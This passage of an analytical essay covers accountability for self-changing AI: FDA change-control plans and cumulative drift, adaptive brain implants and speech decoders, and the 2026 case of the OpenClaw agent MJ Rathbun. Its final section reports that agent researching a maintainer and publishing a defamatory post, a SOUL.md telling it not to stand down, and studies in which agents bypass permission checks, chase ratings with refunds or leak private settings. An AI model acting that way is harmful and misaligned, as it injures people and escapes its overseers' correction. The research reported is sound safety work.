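Labels should tell users that the device has a plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After each update, the label should describe the version the user has and leave out changes not yet made to it. Among devices with a plan for notifying users, 70% used labels or instructions and only 33% used notices in the software, though many used more than one method. Doctors are unlikely to reread the instructions for software they use every day, so an on-screen notice seems a reasonable minimum.

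Each device has one authorised plan at a time, and that plan has its own title and version number. A participant in the FDA's webinar pointed out that a plan revised several times could start out as "version 9" before the device had changed. Confusing numbers make it harder to work out later which plan governed a faulty version of the device.

### Losing five points, half a point at a time

An invented example shows why it matters what the manufacturer compares an update with. A device finds 90% of cancers. Its plan allows any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than half a percentage point from the previous version, perhaps because the updates also reduce false alarms. After ten updates that each lower sensitivity by the full half point, the device finds 85% of cancers, even though every update met the plan's limit.

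| Version | Sensitivity | Loss since previous version | Loss since original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | | |
| Update 1 | 89.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Update 2 | 89.0% | 0.5 points | 1.0 point |
| Update 5 | 87.5% | 0.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Update 10 | 85.0% | 0.5 points | 5.0 points |

Although every update passes, the device now misses cancer in 1,500 of 10,000 people who have it, up from 1,000. Nobody decided to accept this increase, which is an example of drift.

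If the plan applies the same half-point limit to the comparison with the original, the second update fails because the device has by then lost a full point. In general, with a limit of *m* and *n* updates, comparing each update with the previous version allows a total loss of *n* × *m*, while comparing it with the original allows a total loss of at most *m*.

Comparing each update only with the original would also let some declines go unnoticed. Suppose early updates raised sensitivity from 90% to 95%. A later update that brought it back to 90% would match the original but miss twice as many cancers as the version doctors had come to rely on. The FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the original and the one before it. It makes sense to run all three on the same recent cases, since an old score doesn't show how the original would do with today's patients and scanners.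 The manufacturer then has to keep the original in working order.

Small losses in sensitivity are hard to measure. With 400 cancers in the test set, the standard error of a measured sensitivity of 90% is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 400), or 1.5 points, which is three times the half-point allowance. Reducing it to a quarter of a point would take 14,400 cancers. Testing both versions on the same patients usually reduces the number needed, but a manufacturer that promises to detect half-point losses still needs a lot of data. If the manufacturer uses the same test set repeatedly, its developers may learn what scores well on those cases. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will prevent this.

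An update can make software worse for some patients without changing its average performance. If sensitivity rises by one point for 90% of patients and falls by nine points for the other 10%, overall sensitivity stays the same. A good plan for changes therefore sets performance limits for the groups most at risk as well as for all patients.

Drift could also pass from one product to the next. Many devices reach the market because the manufacturer shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, called the predicate. The law requires a comparison with the predicate as it was before any changes under its plan, and Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025) says that the August 2025 guidance keeps this rule. However, once the FDA has cleared the changed device in a later application, that version can also serve as a predicate. The later application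 is therefore a good time for the FDA to ask how the device compares with the first version.

### Who should do what

The FDA wrote its guidance for manufacturers and gives hospitals and clinicians much less direction. A fair division would make each party responsible for what it controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The goal, training data, tests and release | Follow the plan, monitor results, tell users about changes, and be ready to restore an earlier version |
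| FDA | The limits of the plan | Reject vague plans, inspect records, and act when a manufacturer departs from its plan |
| Hospital | Whether to install the device and keep using it | Check it on local cases, record which version each patient's result came from, and report faults |
| Clinician | The decision about a patient | Know what the current version is for, question results that don't fit, and report errors |

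Hospitals have good reason to watch new devices closely. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes a study of 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them were involved in 182 recalls, most commonly because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A hospital cannot repeat all the manufacturer's tests, but it can run an update on a few hundred of its own past cases and check for unexpected results.

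It would be unfair to expect individual clinicians to notice drift. If the software's sensitivity fell from 90% to 85%, a doctor who sees 20 cancers a year would see only one more missed, on average. Doctors who rely on AI may also lose some of their skill, as the Polish colonoscopy study suggested. Blaming them for the decline would make them a moral crumple zone. They are responsible for errors they could reasonably have caught, such as an all-clear for a patient with an obvious lump.

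### When a hospital's own patients retrain the device

One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends ventilator settings. The manufacturer retrains it for patients with a particular disorder, tests it against their outcomes, and installs the new version only at the hospitals where it applies. In another version of the example, the manufacturer has to use a different reference standard, meaning a different way of deciding the right answer. It must then submit a new application, even though the plan listed the change itself.

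The manufacturer stays in charge in both versions. It would be harder to say who was in charge if each hospital's software retrained itself monthly on that hospital's records. The hospital would not have written the learning algorithm, but its patients and habits would shape the results, and the manufacturer might never see them.

Software that learns from a hospital's records can copy its doctors' mistakes. If the doctors have long given small patients too much air, software that learns from their settings will do the same. Once the doctors start following the software, the records also contain its own earlier advice, and it may strengthen a bias as Glickman and Sharot's network did. Judging the software by patient outcomes, as the manufacturer does in the FDA's example, reduces both dangers.

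But one hospital may have too few patients to tell whether retraining has made results worse. Suppose it treats 40 people a year with the disorder, and four of them usually have complications. If retraining raises the rate from 10% to 15%, there will be about two more cases a year, which could easily be chance. A manufacturer that combines results from 50 hospitals could detect such a rise, but if every hospital has its own version, those results come from 50 different devices. The manufacturer could still find out whether the retrained versions as a group do worse than the original, so it should keep the original running at some hospitals for comparison.

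A version trained at one hospital should do at least as well as the original on that hospital's patients. Doing worse on other people may be acceptable as long as the version stays at that hospital and the patients there stay much the same. If the hospital opens a children's ward, its mix of patients changes, and only the hospital is sure to know in time.

The manufacturer should therefore be responsible for the learning algorithm, the limits on it and the decision to allow local learning. It cannot excuse itself, as Matthias's lift manufacturer did, by saying that the machine had changed since installation, because it designed the machine to change and promised the FDA that the changes would stay within limits. The hospital should be responsible for keeping accurate records, telling the manufacturer about changes in its patients or equipment, and switching off the learning when staff report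 a problem. The manufacturer should have to provide an off switch so that the hospital can do this.

A hospital that retrains the model on its own initiative, outside any plan, takes on a developer's duties. The law may need to treat such hospitals separately. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, according to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*. He opposes both regulating these models as commercial devices and leaving them unregulated.

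### Does approval in advance give the manufacturer too much control?

The manufacturer collects the data, runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and releases it. The FDA sees none of this before the release. When the manufacturer next applies, the agency does not intend to re-examine changes that followed the plan. In effect, the FDA still sets the limits on each change but no longer approves it individually. A company that has already promised customers an update has a motive to decide that the update passed, and outsiders may not be able to check. Dabek and colleagues found that only 72% of plans reported all four elements they looked for: a list of changes, a protocol, a notification plan and an impact assessment.

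Manufacturers run most of the tests in an ordinary application too. Under a plan, they must set the pass mark before they see the results, so they can't choose whichever measure happens to look good. They must also keep the records they would otherwise have submitted, and the FDA can take action against a device that departs from its plan. OpenAI was under no such constraint when it let good results with users outweigh its testers' doubts. Requiring a new application for every change also harms patients whose doctors use a version with a known fault while the manufacturer waits for approval. The recall figures show that devices can go wrong soon after the FDA has reviewed them. This is a reason to be wary of approving future versions in advance, but also a reason not to expect too much from another review.

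This reply is convincing for narrow changes that a person checks before release. It is weaker for automatic updates, because a bad change may affect a patient before anyone has looked at it. A plan also covers only the faults its writers thought of. OpenAI's tests did not measure flattery, and a plan written by the same people might have left it out too. The FDA could reduce both problems by testing a sample of updates on cases the manufacturer has never seen and making manufacturers publish the results for every version.

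Plans also depend on the manufacturer controlling the model, which may not be the case with generative AI (AI that writes text or creates images). A generative AI product may use a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company supplies and updates. In its 2025 webinar, the FDA confirmed that the guidance covers generative AI but gave no specific advice on it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency does not appear to have authorised any generative AI device yet.

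In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate such devices. Its discussion paper contains 26 questions, including some about foundation models and AI agents. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* notes that monitoring after sale may have to cover the foundation model as well as the manufacturer's own model. But in a change control plan, the manufacturer promises to test each change before it reaches patients, and monitoring would come too late for that. To keep the promise, the manufacturer needs a contract that lets it continue using the old foundation model until the new one has passed its tests.

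## Brain implants that adapt to their users

A person cannot stop using a brain implant as easily as a hospital can switch off a ventilator program that has learned badly and go back to an older one. The implant reads signals from the nervous system and may send current back into it. People call two rather different kinds of device adaptive. A stimulator for Parkinson's disease varies its current within limits set by a clinician, and follows the same rule until the clinician changes it. A brain–computer interface turns brain signals into words or movements, and some also change their own rule for interpreting those signals.

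### A stimulator that follows a fixed rule

Deep brain stimulation treats Parkinson's disease by sending current through thin wires into brain areas that help control movement. Ordinary stimulation is constant, although symptoms come and go as each dose of medication takes effect and wears off. Adaptive stimulation also uses the wires to record brain activity. It tracks a rhythm of 8 to 30 cycles per second, which tends to be strong when symptoms are bad and weak when the medication is working.

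Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues (2024), in *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy*, describe how clinicians set up a stimulator made by the company Medtronic:

1. While the patient is off medication, the clinician finds the strongest safe current that controls the symptoms with few side effects. This is the upper limit.
2. While the patient is on medication, the clinician finds the weakest current that still controls the symptoms. This is the lower limit.
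3. With the patient off medication again, the clinician measures the rhythm for 30 seconds at each limit. Its average strength at the weaker current becomes the upper threshold, and its average at the stronger current becomes the lower threshold.
4. In daily use, the stimulator raises the current when the rhythm is above the upper threshold, lowers it when the rhythm is below the lower one, and otherwise leaves it alone.

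Suppose the thresholds are 2.0 and 1.2 units. The current rises at a reading of 2.3, stays the same at 1.6, and falls at 1.0. By default, it takes two and a half minutes to rise and five to fall. Another mode uses a single threshold and moves the current between its limits in a quarter of a second, too fast for anyone to approve each change. Patients in the trial could pause adaptive stimulation at any time and return to their earlier constant settings.

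The current changes throughout the day but the rule that sets it does not, so the system is fixed between clinic visits. Heartbeats and movement can contaminate the recording. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease*, a study of eight patients, reports that this interference caused wrong adjustments, though six of the patients chose to keep adaptive stimulation. The clinician's limits on the current restrict how much harm a wrong adjustment can do. The lower limit matters too, because symptoms sometimes returned in at least one earlier study that let the current drop to zero.

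*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main trial, which enrolled 68 people who were already stable on constant stimulation. The trial evaluated the two-threshold mode in 40 of them and the single-threshold mode in 35, and many tried both. It measured "on" time, when symptoms are well controlled, and counted only the hours without troublesome involuntary movements. A patient counted as a success if adaptive stimulation reduced this time by less than two hours a day. The goal was for half the patients to succeed, and 91% did so with two thresholds and 79% with one.

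That was a low bar, since someone who lost an hour and fifty minutes of good time every day would have passed. The researchers also added the two-hour limit after the trial had begun. On average, patients did much better than required. According to Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)*, they gained 1.3 hours of good time a day with two thresholds and 0.6 hours with one, and 44 of the 45 who reached the evaluation chose to stay on adaptive stimulation. But patients knew when adaptive stimulation was on, and 23 people had dropped out earlier, largely because of screening criteria or for personal reasons. Medtronic accepts that the trial cannot show adaptive stimulation to be superior.

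### A decoder that changes with its user

Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, followed a 45-year-old man whose amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) had paralysed him and badly impaired his speech. Surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech movements. When he tries to speak, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which sounds he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words. The words appear on a screen. He can correct them, rate their accuracy, and have the computer speak the sentence in a voice modelled on his own.

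The signals the electrodes pick up shift slowly, so the software keeps recalibrating the decoder, the part that turns signals into words, while he uses it. This is self-modification, because the same brain activity may produce a different word next month.

The man also changed how he used the implant. At first he tried to speak aloud, but he later switched to mouthing words silently because it was less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 words a minute to more than 50. In tests, the decoder got over 99% of words right when he vocalised and 96.5% when he spoke silently. Engineers call a decoder co-adaptive when it and its user adjust to each other. If such a system starts making more mistakes, the cause could be a change in the decoder or in the user. In this case, it could also be a change the researchers made, since they replaced the neural network with a better design after about 600 days.

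He used the system for more than 3,800 hours at home without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. Of 183,060 sentences, he rated 53.3% as correct straight away, corrected another 12.9% and rated 26.1% as mostly correct. The other 7.7%, about 14,000 sentences, were wrong.

An adaptive decoder can also learn to follow the wrong signal. In *Non-invasive brain-machine interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) recorded brain activity through the scalp with a cap, which requires no surgery but gives a much noisier signal. People usually look where they want a cursor to go, so a decoder might learn to follow their eye movements instead of their attempts to move a limb. A person could then press a button by glancing at it. To prevent this, the researchers displayed instructions such as "left leg" at random places on the screen, so that where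 someone looked did not predict which movement they were attempting. They trained a neural network on these recordings and then froze it. Only a simpler second stage, which turns the network's output into cursor movement, kept adapting.

This seems a sensible compromise. The second stage corrected biases that developed from one day to the next, while the frozen network limited what the decoder could treat as a command. It was not always enough. The researchers had to retrain the network twice for a paralysed participant, and on another day, when he had severe phantom pain, they could not train a good decoder.

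### What the AI assistant contributed

Lee and colleagues also added an AI assistant, or "copilot", that guesses what the user is trying to do and helps them do it. They tested it with three people without disabilities and one man who was paralysed from the waist down.

In the cursor task, the assistant estimated which of several targets the person wanted and pulled the cursor towards it at every step. *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a review, reports that with the assistant, people without disabilities hit 2.1 times as many targets per minute, and the paralysed man hit 3.9 times as many. The assistant therefore accounted for about 52% of the assisted hit rate for people without disabilities (1 − 1/2.1) and 74% for the paralysed man (1 − 1/3.9). It helped mainly with settling on the target. In an earlier version of the paper, Lee and colleagues found no significant change in how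 long people took to reach a target, but the median time they needed to settle on it fell from 4.74 seconds to 0.05.

In the other task, participants steered a robotic arm to pick up a particular block and place it on a particular cross. The assistant used a camera to find the blocks and crosses, and gripped or released a block once the arm was within 2.54 centimetres of the right spot. Without the assistant, participants had to hold the arm still over a block to pick it up. The supplement to the published paper, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (2025), gives the number of successful attempts.

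| Participant | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Paralysed man | 0 of 32 | 10 of 32 (31%) |
| First person without a disability | 10 of 32 (31%) | 25 of 32 (78%) |
| Second | 3 of 16 (19%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| Third | 12 of 32 (38%) | 30 of 32 (94%) |

All ten of the paralysed man's successes depended both on the assistant and on him steering the arm to the right block. In a longer task that allowed him to fix mistakes, he moved four blocks in about six and a half minutes, according to UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025).

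Most patients may not see the same gains. The researchers had tested two other paraplegic people for a day but did not continue with them because their attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough signals. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández points out that the study had only one patient and its tasks did not simulate daily life.

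### The wrong block and the wrong sentence

In one of the paralysed man's trials, the arm picked up the wrong block, a result nobody had intended. He was steering, but a rule written by the engineers selected which nearby block to grip, based on the arm's position and the direction he seemed to be moving it.

A wrong sentence can do more damage. A man might try to tell his sister "I'm not selling the house", and the decoder might miss the word "not". Card's participant sees the words before deciding whether the computer should speak them. If this man's interface instead speaks at once, in his own voice, he cannot stop the sentence in time, and his sister has good reason to think he meant it.

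It may also be hard to establish afterwards what Card's participant tried to say. He can switch on a privacy mode that stops the system recording his data. He surely should have that option, but if a mistake happens in privacy mode, there is no brain recording to check. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* adds that it may be difficult to tell an intended harmful act from a decoding error in young patients, because their frontal lobes are still developing.

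Better decoding might not remove the problem. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, discusses Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive a Neuralink implant, who played chess by imagining the cursor moving. An intention ordinarily leads directly to a movement, but with an interface it leads to an imagined movement, which the device detects and carries out. Chess players also imagine moves while considering them. If Arbaugh pictured a pawn going to d4, decided on d3, and the device played d4, Mehta would call the move voluntary but unintentional and attribute it to the user and the tool together.

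Mehta argues against having the device wait for the most vivid signal, saying that vividness varies greatly between people and that no study has found a marker in the brain that separates imagining an act from intending it. That is a good reason not to rely on brain signals alone, though a separate click to confirm each move would prevent most such errors. It also seems odd to call the move voluntary if the player was still making up his mind, because he was voluntarily thinking about d4, not voluntarily playing it.

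### A tool, an extended agent or a set of duties

Many people think of the interface as a tool and hold its user responsible. *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, a review, reports that some ethicists compare the user to a driver or a dog owner, and that most researchers in one survey agreed that users are responsible for what they do and say through the device. *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports strong support for this view in a German survey, but adds that users apparently tend to deny responsibility for acts that fail or cause harm. These denials may be self-serving, but they may also be accurate, since only the user knows what he was trying to do.

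The comparison works when the user can intervene. A driver can brake and a dog owner can hold the lead, but the man in the example cannot stop the sentence. At most, he is responsible for choosing an interface that speaks without his approval, much as the driver with epilepsy is responsible for choosing to drive. He deserves little blame even for that choice if the alternative was to speak too slowly to take part in the conversation. And if the decoder has changed since yesterday, he may no longer be able to judge from experience how far to trust it. The review also mentions treating the unintended act as a flaw in the device, which suits this case better.

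The anthropologist F. Allan Hanson argued in 2009 that people and things can together form an extended agency, and that moral responsibility belongs to the whole. This account describes the robotic arm quite well, because neither the man nor the assistant could have moved the blocks alone. It is less helpful for the sentence. If the man and his decoder jointly told his sister that he was selling the house, he is the only part of that agent who can apologise or pay, so in practice the blame falls on him and he becomes a moral crumple zone. Enlarging the agent to include the engineers would bring back the original problem of how to divide responsibility among its members.

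Most theories of collective responsibility require that all members of a group know they belong to it, intend the outcome as a group, and contribute to that outcome. An implant's user, surgeon and programmers may never have formed such an intention. In *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues therefore ask instead what people in a network of humans and AI owe one another. They call a person responsible to someone for a result if the person owes it to that someone to bring it about. They give more weight to such forward-looking duties than to blame, because the aim is to maintain relationships and improve the system.

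On this view, the developer owes the man who cannot veto his sentences a pause before the computer speaks and a warning when the decoder is unsure. The clinician should check that he can use both. He owes his sister a correction once he realises what the computer said, and she should give him time to make it. None of these duties depends on deciding whether he or the decoder "really" spoke.

But his sister may already have acted on the sentence, perhaps by calling off her move into the house. The developer doesn't answer for that by promising a better version next month. Responsibility here still depends on the ordinary conditions of control and knowledge. The man had no control over the false sentence, so it was not his statement and he is not to blame for it. The developer chose to let the computer speak without the man's approval and must answer for that choice. If he had deliberately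 turned off an available preview before an important conversation, he would share the responsibility.

### Who may change the settings

With the Parkinson's stimulator, the clinician chooses the limits and thresholds, the patient can pause the adaptation, and Medtronic decides what the device is able to do. The trial used commercial stimulators that patients already had implanted, and the researchers unlocked an adaptive function in them through software. A company can therefore give an implant new abilities without another operation. The patient should have to agree to such a change, even if a regulator has approved it, because it may go beyond what they first consented to.

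Researchers are also working on stimulators that would tune themselves. *Transformer-based long-term predictor of subthalamic beta activity in Parkinson's disease* used months of recordings from four patients to develop an algorithm for such a device. The clinician would still control the worst case if the stimulator could adjust its thresholds, but not if it could also adjust its current limits. The patient's judgement matters too. One of the four chose to return to constant stimulation because it suppressed tremor better.

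Interviews suggest that many patients do not want to run the device themselves. In *Changes in Patients' Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people with Parkinson's disease before surgery, and most of them again three and six months later. After surgery, patients wanted less control over the stimulator, not more as the researchers had expected, even though they felt more in control of their lives. Among the 39 patients whose interviews were analysed in detail, the share who gave reasons for wanting no control over the settings rose from 53.8% to 76.9%, while the share who gave reasons for wanting primary control fell from 48.7% to 30.8%. Some gave both kinds of reason. One person who wanted control objected to "someone else having a remote telling me what to do."

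These patients had stimulators that delivered constant stimulation, and many said they trusted the team that programmed the devices. They were not agreeing to let an algorithm or a company change the settings. Merner and colleagues also describe earlier interviews about self-adjusting stimulators with people who had implants for depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Most of them did not want sole or primary control either, and preferred to leave the settings to their clinicians. It seems right to let patients delegate the tuning, as long as they can find out what has changed and go back to settings that worked.

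### When the company withdraws support

A right to return an implant to an earlier state does little good if nobody maintains the device. In 2019, Second Sight discontinued a retinal implant that gave blind people limited vision, and people who still had the implant later struggled to get repairs.

If an implant's maker closes, the consequences depend partly on how the device adapts. A stimulator with a fixed rule would probably keep working for a while, though clinicians would eventually need a new battery or the company's equipment to adjust it. A decoder that needs constant recalibration could fail much sooner if the recalibration software stopped working, because brain signals keep shifting. Card's participant also depends on a cart of research computers and on carers who know how to connect them. Without support, he could lose his main way of talking to his family, and probably his job.

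Medtronic's trial offered participants continued access to adaptive stimulation until its commercial approval, but a company can keep such a promise only while it has the money. Before anyone has surgery, the company should set aside money for repairs or removal, and arrange for another firm or hospital to take over the software if the company closes. Hanson's idea is more persuasive here than it was about blame. A man who speaks through a decoder loses part of his ability to act when someone switches it off, and a refund for the hardware would not make up for that.

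## The software agent that could edit its own instructions

In February 2026, a software agent called MJ Rathbun published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular programming library. Shambaugh could not find out who was running the agent. It used OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model act through a person's computer and online accounts. An OpenClaw agent works from a file of standing instructions that both the agent and its owner can rewrite.

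### A rejected contribution and an angry blog post

The library, matplotlib, draws charts, and people download it about 130 million times a month. On 10 February, according to Longterm Wiki, the agent proposed a change to matplotlib's code on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review software. In the agent's own test, the change cut the time for one operation by 36%. Shambaugh saw that the contributor was an AI agent and closed the proposal. Matplotlib accepts new code only if a person can show that they understand it, and he had set this small task aside for beginners to practise on. He explains in a post, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), that the maintainers later decided the gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code anyway.

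The agent looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, searched the web for personal information about him, and published a blog post of about 1,100 words. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reports that the post called him insecure and prejudiced and presented invented details as fact. The agent then linked to the post under the rejected proposal. The agent's own log of the episode, Rathbun's *Two Hours of War* (2026), records the post under the heading "Counterattack" and lists lessons such as "Research is weaponizable" and "Fight back". The agent soon apologised but left the post online. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent.

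Shambaugh collected the agent's GitHub activity records and found that it had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. He writes in a later post under the same title on his blog, The Shamblog, that the agent published the attack eight hours into this 59-hour run.

### What the operator said

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack. In a statement that The Shamblog quotes, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator had told it to set its own reminders to look for projects, submit fixes and blog about its work. The operator had also switched between models from several providers.

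By this account, the operator mostly sent the agent a few words at a time. When the agent reported a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually replied, "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and claimed to have replied "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the bad reaction. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator apologised to Shambaugh *if* the experiment had harmed him. The operator never explained why the agent stayed on for six more days.

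Much of this is impossible to check.

| Question | Public evidence | What rests on the operator's word |
|---|---|---|
| Was an agent at work? | 59 hours of regular activity on GitHub | That it had very little guidance |
| Who wanted the attack? | The post, the link to it and the apology | That the operator neither ordered nor read it |
| What were its instructions? | Two matching copies of the file, one missing its last lines | That this file was in force on 11 February |
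| Which model wrote the attack? | None | That several models took turns |

The matching copies are weaker evidence than they look, because the operator provided one and could also post to the agent's blog, where the other appeared.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was only pretending to be an agent at 5%. These odds seem about right. The long run of activity is good evidence against a person pretending to be an agent. It is much weaker evidence against an order from the operator, who had eight hours to send one and needed only seconds to type it. Willison (2026), commenting on Shambaugh's first post, thought the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do by itself, but pointed out that it is trivial to prompt one to do such things. In favour of the operator's account,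 the agent attacked nobody else and apologised, which a troll would have had little reason to arrange.

### How an agent changes while its weights stay fixed

OpenClaw's SOUL.md file describes the agent's personality and how it should behave, and its MEMORY.md file stores what the agent has learned. According to *ASTELD* (2026), which classifies autonomous agents, both are ordinary text files that the software loads into the model's input at startup. Agents can also use skills, which are written procedures for particular jobs. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes how a new agent starts by asking its owner about its name, style and preferences, and how both continue to adapt the agent afterwards.

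Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, express the effect of saved experience in a formula:

*y* = π<sub>θ</sub>([*x*; *M*(*x*)])

Here *x* is the task, *M*(*x*) is the saved experience the agent retrieves for it, π<sub>θ</sub> is the model with weights θ, and *y* is what the agent does. A change in *M* can change *y* even if θ stays the same. Suppose an agent writes a note that maintainers who reject good code are hiding something. The next time someone rejects its code, the model reads the note together with the rejection and may respond with an accusation it would not have made without the note.

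A mistake therefore matters more if the agent saves it for later use. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compares two coding agents that bypass a permission check. One keeps no record of how it did this and may never do it again. The other saves the trick as a skill, earns a high score with it and uses it in later jobs. A model trained on those jobs may learn the trick too.

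In Rathbun's case, the operator replaced the model from time to time, while the agent managed its own reminders, which determined what it did next. Nobody has established who wrote the decisive lines of SOUL.md. OpenClaw's default file includes the lines "You're becoming someone" and "This file is yours to evolve". Rathbun's version included "You're important. Your a scientific programming God!" and instructions not to stand down or let people "bully or intimidate" it.

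The spelling mistake suggests that a person typed the line about God. The operator could not say when "Don't stand down" and a line about championing free speech had entered the file, or which model had added or altered them. The operator guessed that the file had gradually changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. OpenClaw encouraged the agent to rewrite its own instructions, but nobody has shown that the agent wrote the important ones.

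### Agents that become less safe with practice

Zhao and colleagues tested whether harmless experience can make an agent less safe. Agents built on seven language models first did ordinary tasks on websites or in a simulated household and saved what they had learned. The researchers then gave them harmful requests. The models' weights never changed, but all seven agents carried out more harmful requests than before on all three safety tests.

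Prompt length alone can affect a model, so the researchers also replaced the saved experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful requests that five of the agents carried out on one of the web tests.

| Model | Before | With saved experience | With extra text of the same length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
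| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the saved experience evidently caused most of the increase. It consisted of ways to get tasks done, with no examples of refusing. Retrieving more of it at once made the agents even less safe. When the researchers let the agents save refusals as well, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests but also refused more harmless ones.

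The decline can also be sudden. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that remembered its past cases. Its safety held steady, then collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and begun to treat refunds as the way to get high ratings, much as GPT-4o learned that flattery pleased its users. In another test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it saved strategies from its own work and 54.4% afterwards. Telling it to treat its memories only as references raised the refusal rate to 66.9%.

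These results make it plausible that an agent could lose some of its restraint within days. They are weaker evidence about Rathbun, because the agents in the main tests were obeying harmful requests, and nobody is known to have asked Rathbun for an attack. Rathbun's GitHub account was only 11 days old, and the published SOUL.md could explain the post without any drift.

### Why the missing history matters

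How seriously the operator is at fault depends on who wrote the instruction in SOUL.md not to let humans intimidate the agent. If the operator wrote it, they knowingly set up a combative agent that could publish anything. If the agent added it after reading Moltbook, the operator's fault was failing to check a file that the agent had permission to rewrite. The operator is at fault either way, but the first fault is more serious because the operator knew what the instructions were. Without dated versions of the file, nobody can tell who wrote the instruction.

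Undoing a bad change requires the same record, because someone has to know when the change happened and what the file contained before. Shao and colleagues could trace the refund problem to particular rounds because they had kept logs. Rathbun's operator could only have guessed which lines to remove. Even restoring SOUL.md might not have been enough, since the agent could have saved memories while following the bad version, and those would still affect it.

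Keeping a history of changes would have taken almost no effort. Programmers routinely use a tool called Git to record each change to a text file, with its date and author, and Rathbun used Git to publish the attack. OpenClaw had a much weaker safeguard, an instruction in Rathbun's file that the agent should inform its user if it changed the file. The record therefore depended on the agent whose changes needed checking. Separate software should keep the log where the agent cannot edit it.

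Such a log should also name the model that made each change. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a complete list of updates can still miss drift if the criterion for choosing updates has also changed. Rathbun's operator kept switching models, and each may have used a different criterion for what belonged in the file.

Some evidence suggests that a history helps to prevent harm as well as explain it. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 21 combinations of four agents, including OpenClaw, with various methods of saving skills. They gave the agents a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, erased everything except the saved skills, and then set only harmless tasks. Agents saved unsafe skills in all 21 combinations, and in 15 those skills led to harm during the later harmless tasks. In one example, an agent asked to set up a new copy of a project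 follows a saved skill and sends the user's private settings to an outside address.

The researchers then added a filter to OpenClaw that read each skill together with its origin, revisions and past results. It cut unsafe steps out of new skills and retired skills that kept causing harm. The share of harmless tasks that ended in harm fell from 21.3% to 4.0%. The experiment doesn't show how much of this drop came from using the skills' history and how much from cutting out unsafe steps.

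### The operator, the software's makers and the model providers

The operator bears most of the responsibility. Rathbun's operator chose the agent's task, gave it accounts, told it not to ask before replying, and could switch it off at any time. Rafaela Vasquez, by contrast, supervised a car that Uber had designed and sent out. Rathbun's operator had control but escaped blame by staying anonymous, which is the opposite of a moral crumple zone.

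The operator may well not have foreseen a personal attack. The instructions were fairly tame, nobody had told the agent to hurt anyone, and its "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole". Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack of this kind outside a laboratory. But it was easy to foresee that an agent with "strong opinions" and a blog would sooner or later publish something false or offensive about somebody, and the operator had arranged not to see its posts before they were published.

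The defence that the agent acted alone fails completely for the following six days, when the operator left it on. Once the agent had reported the reaction, the operator knew what it had done and could have deleted the post, withdrawn the agent's access to GitHub or shut it down, as the operator eventually did. A comment from the agent's account wrongly argued that an operator can do little to an autonomous agent except add a note to its prompt. Californian law also no longer allows the defence in court.

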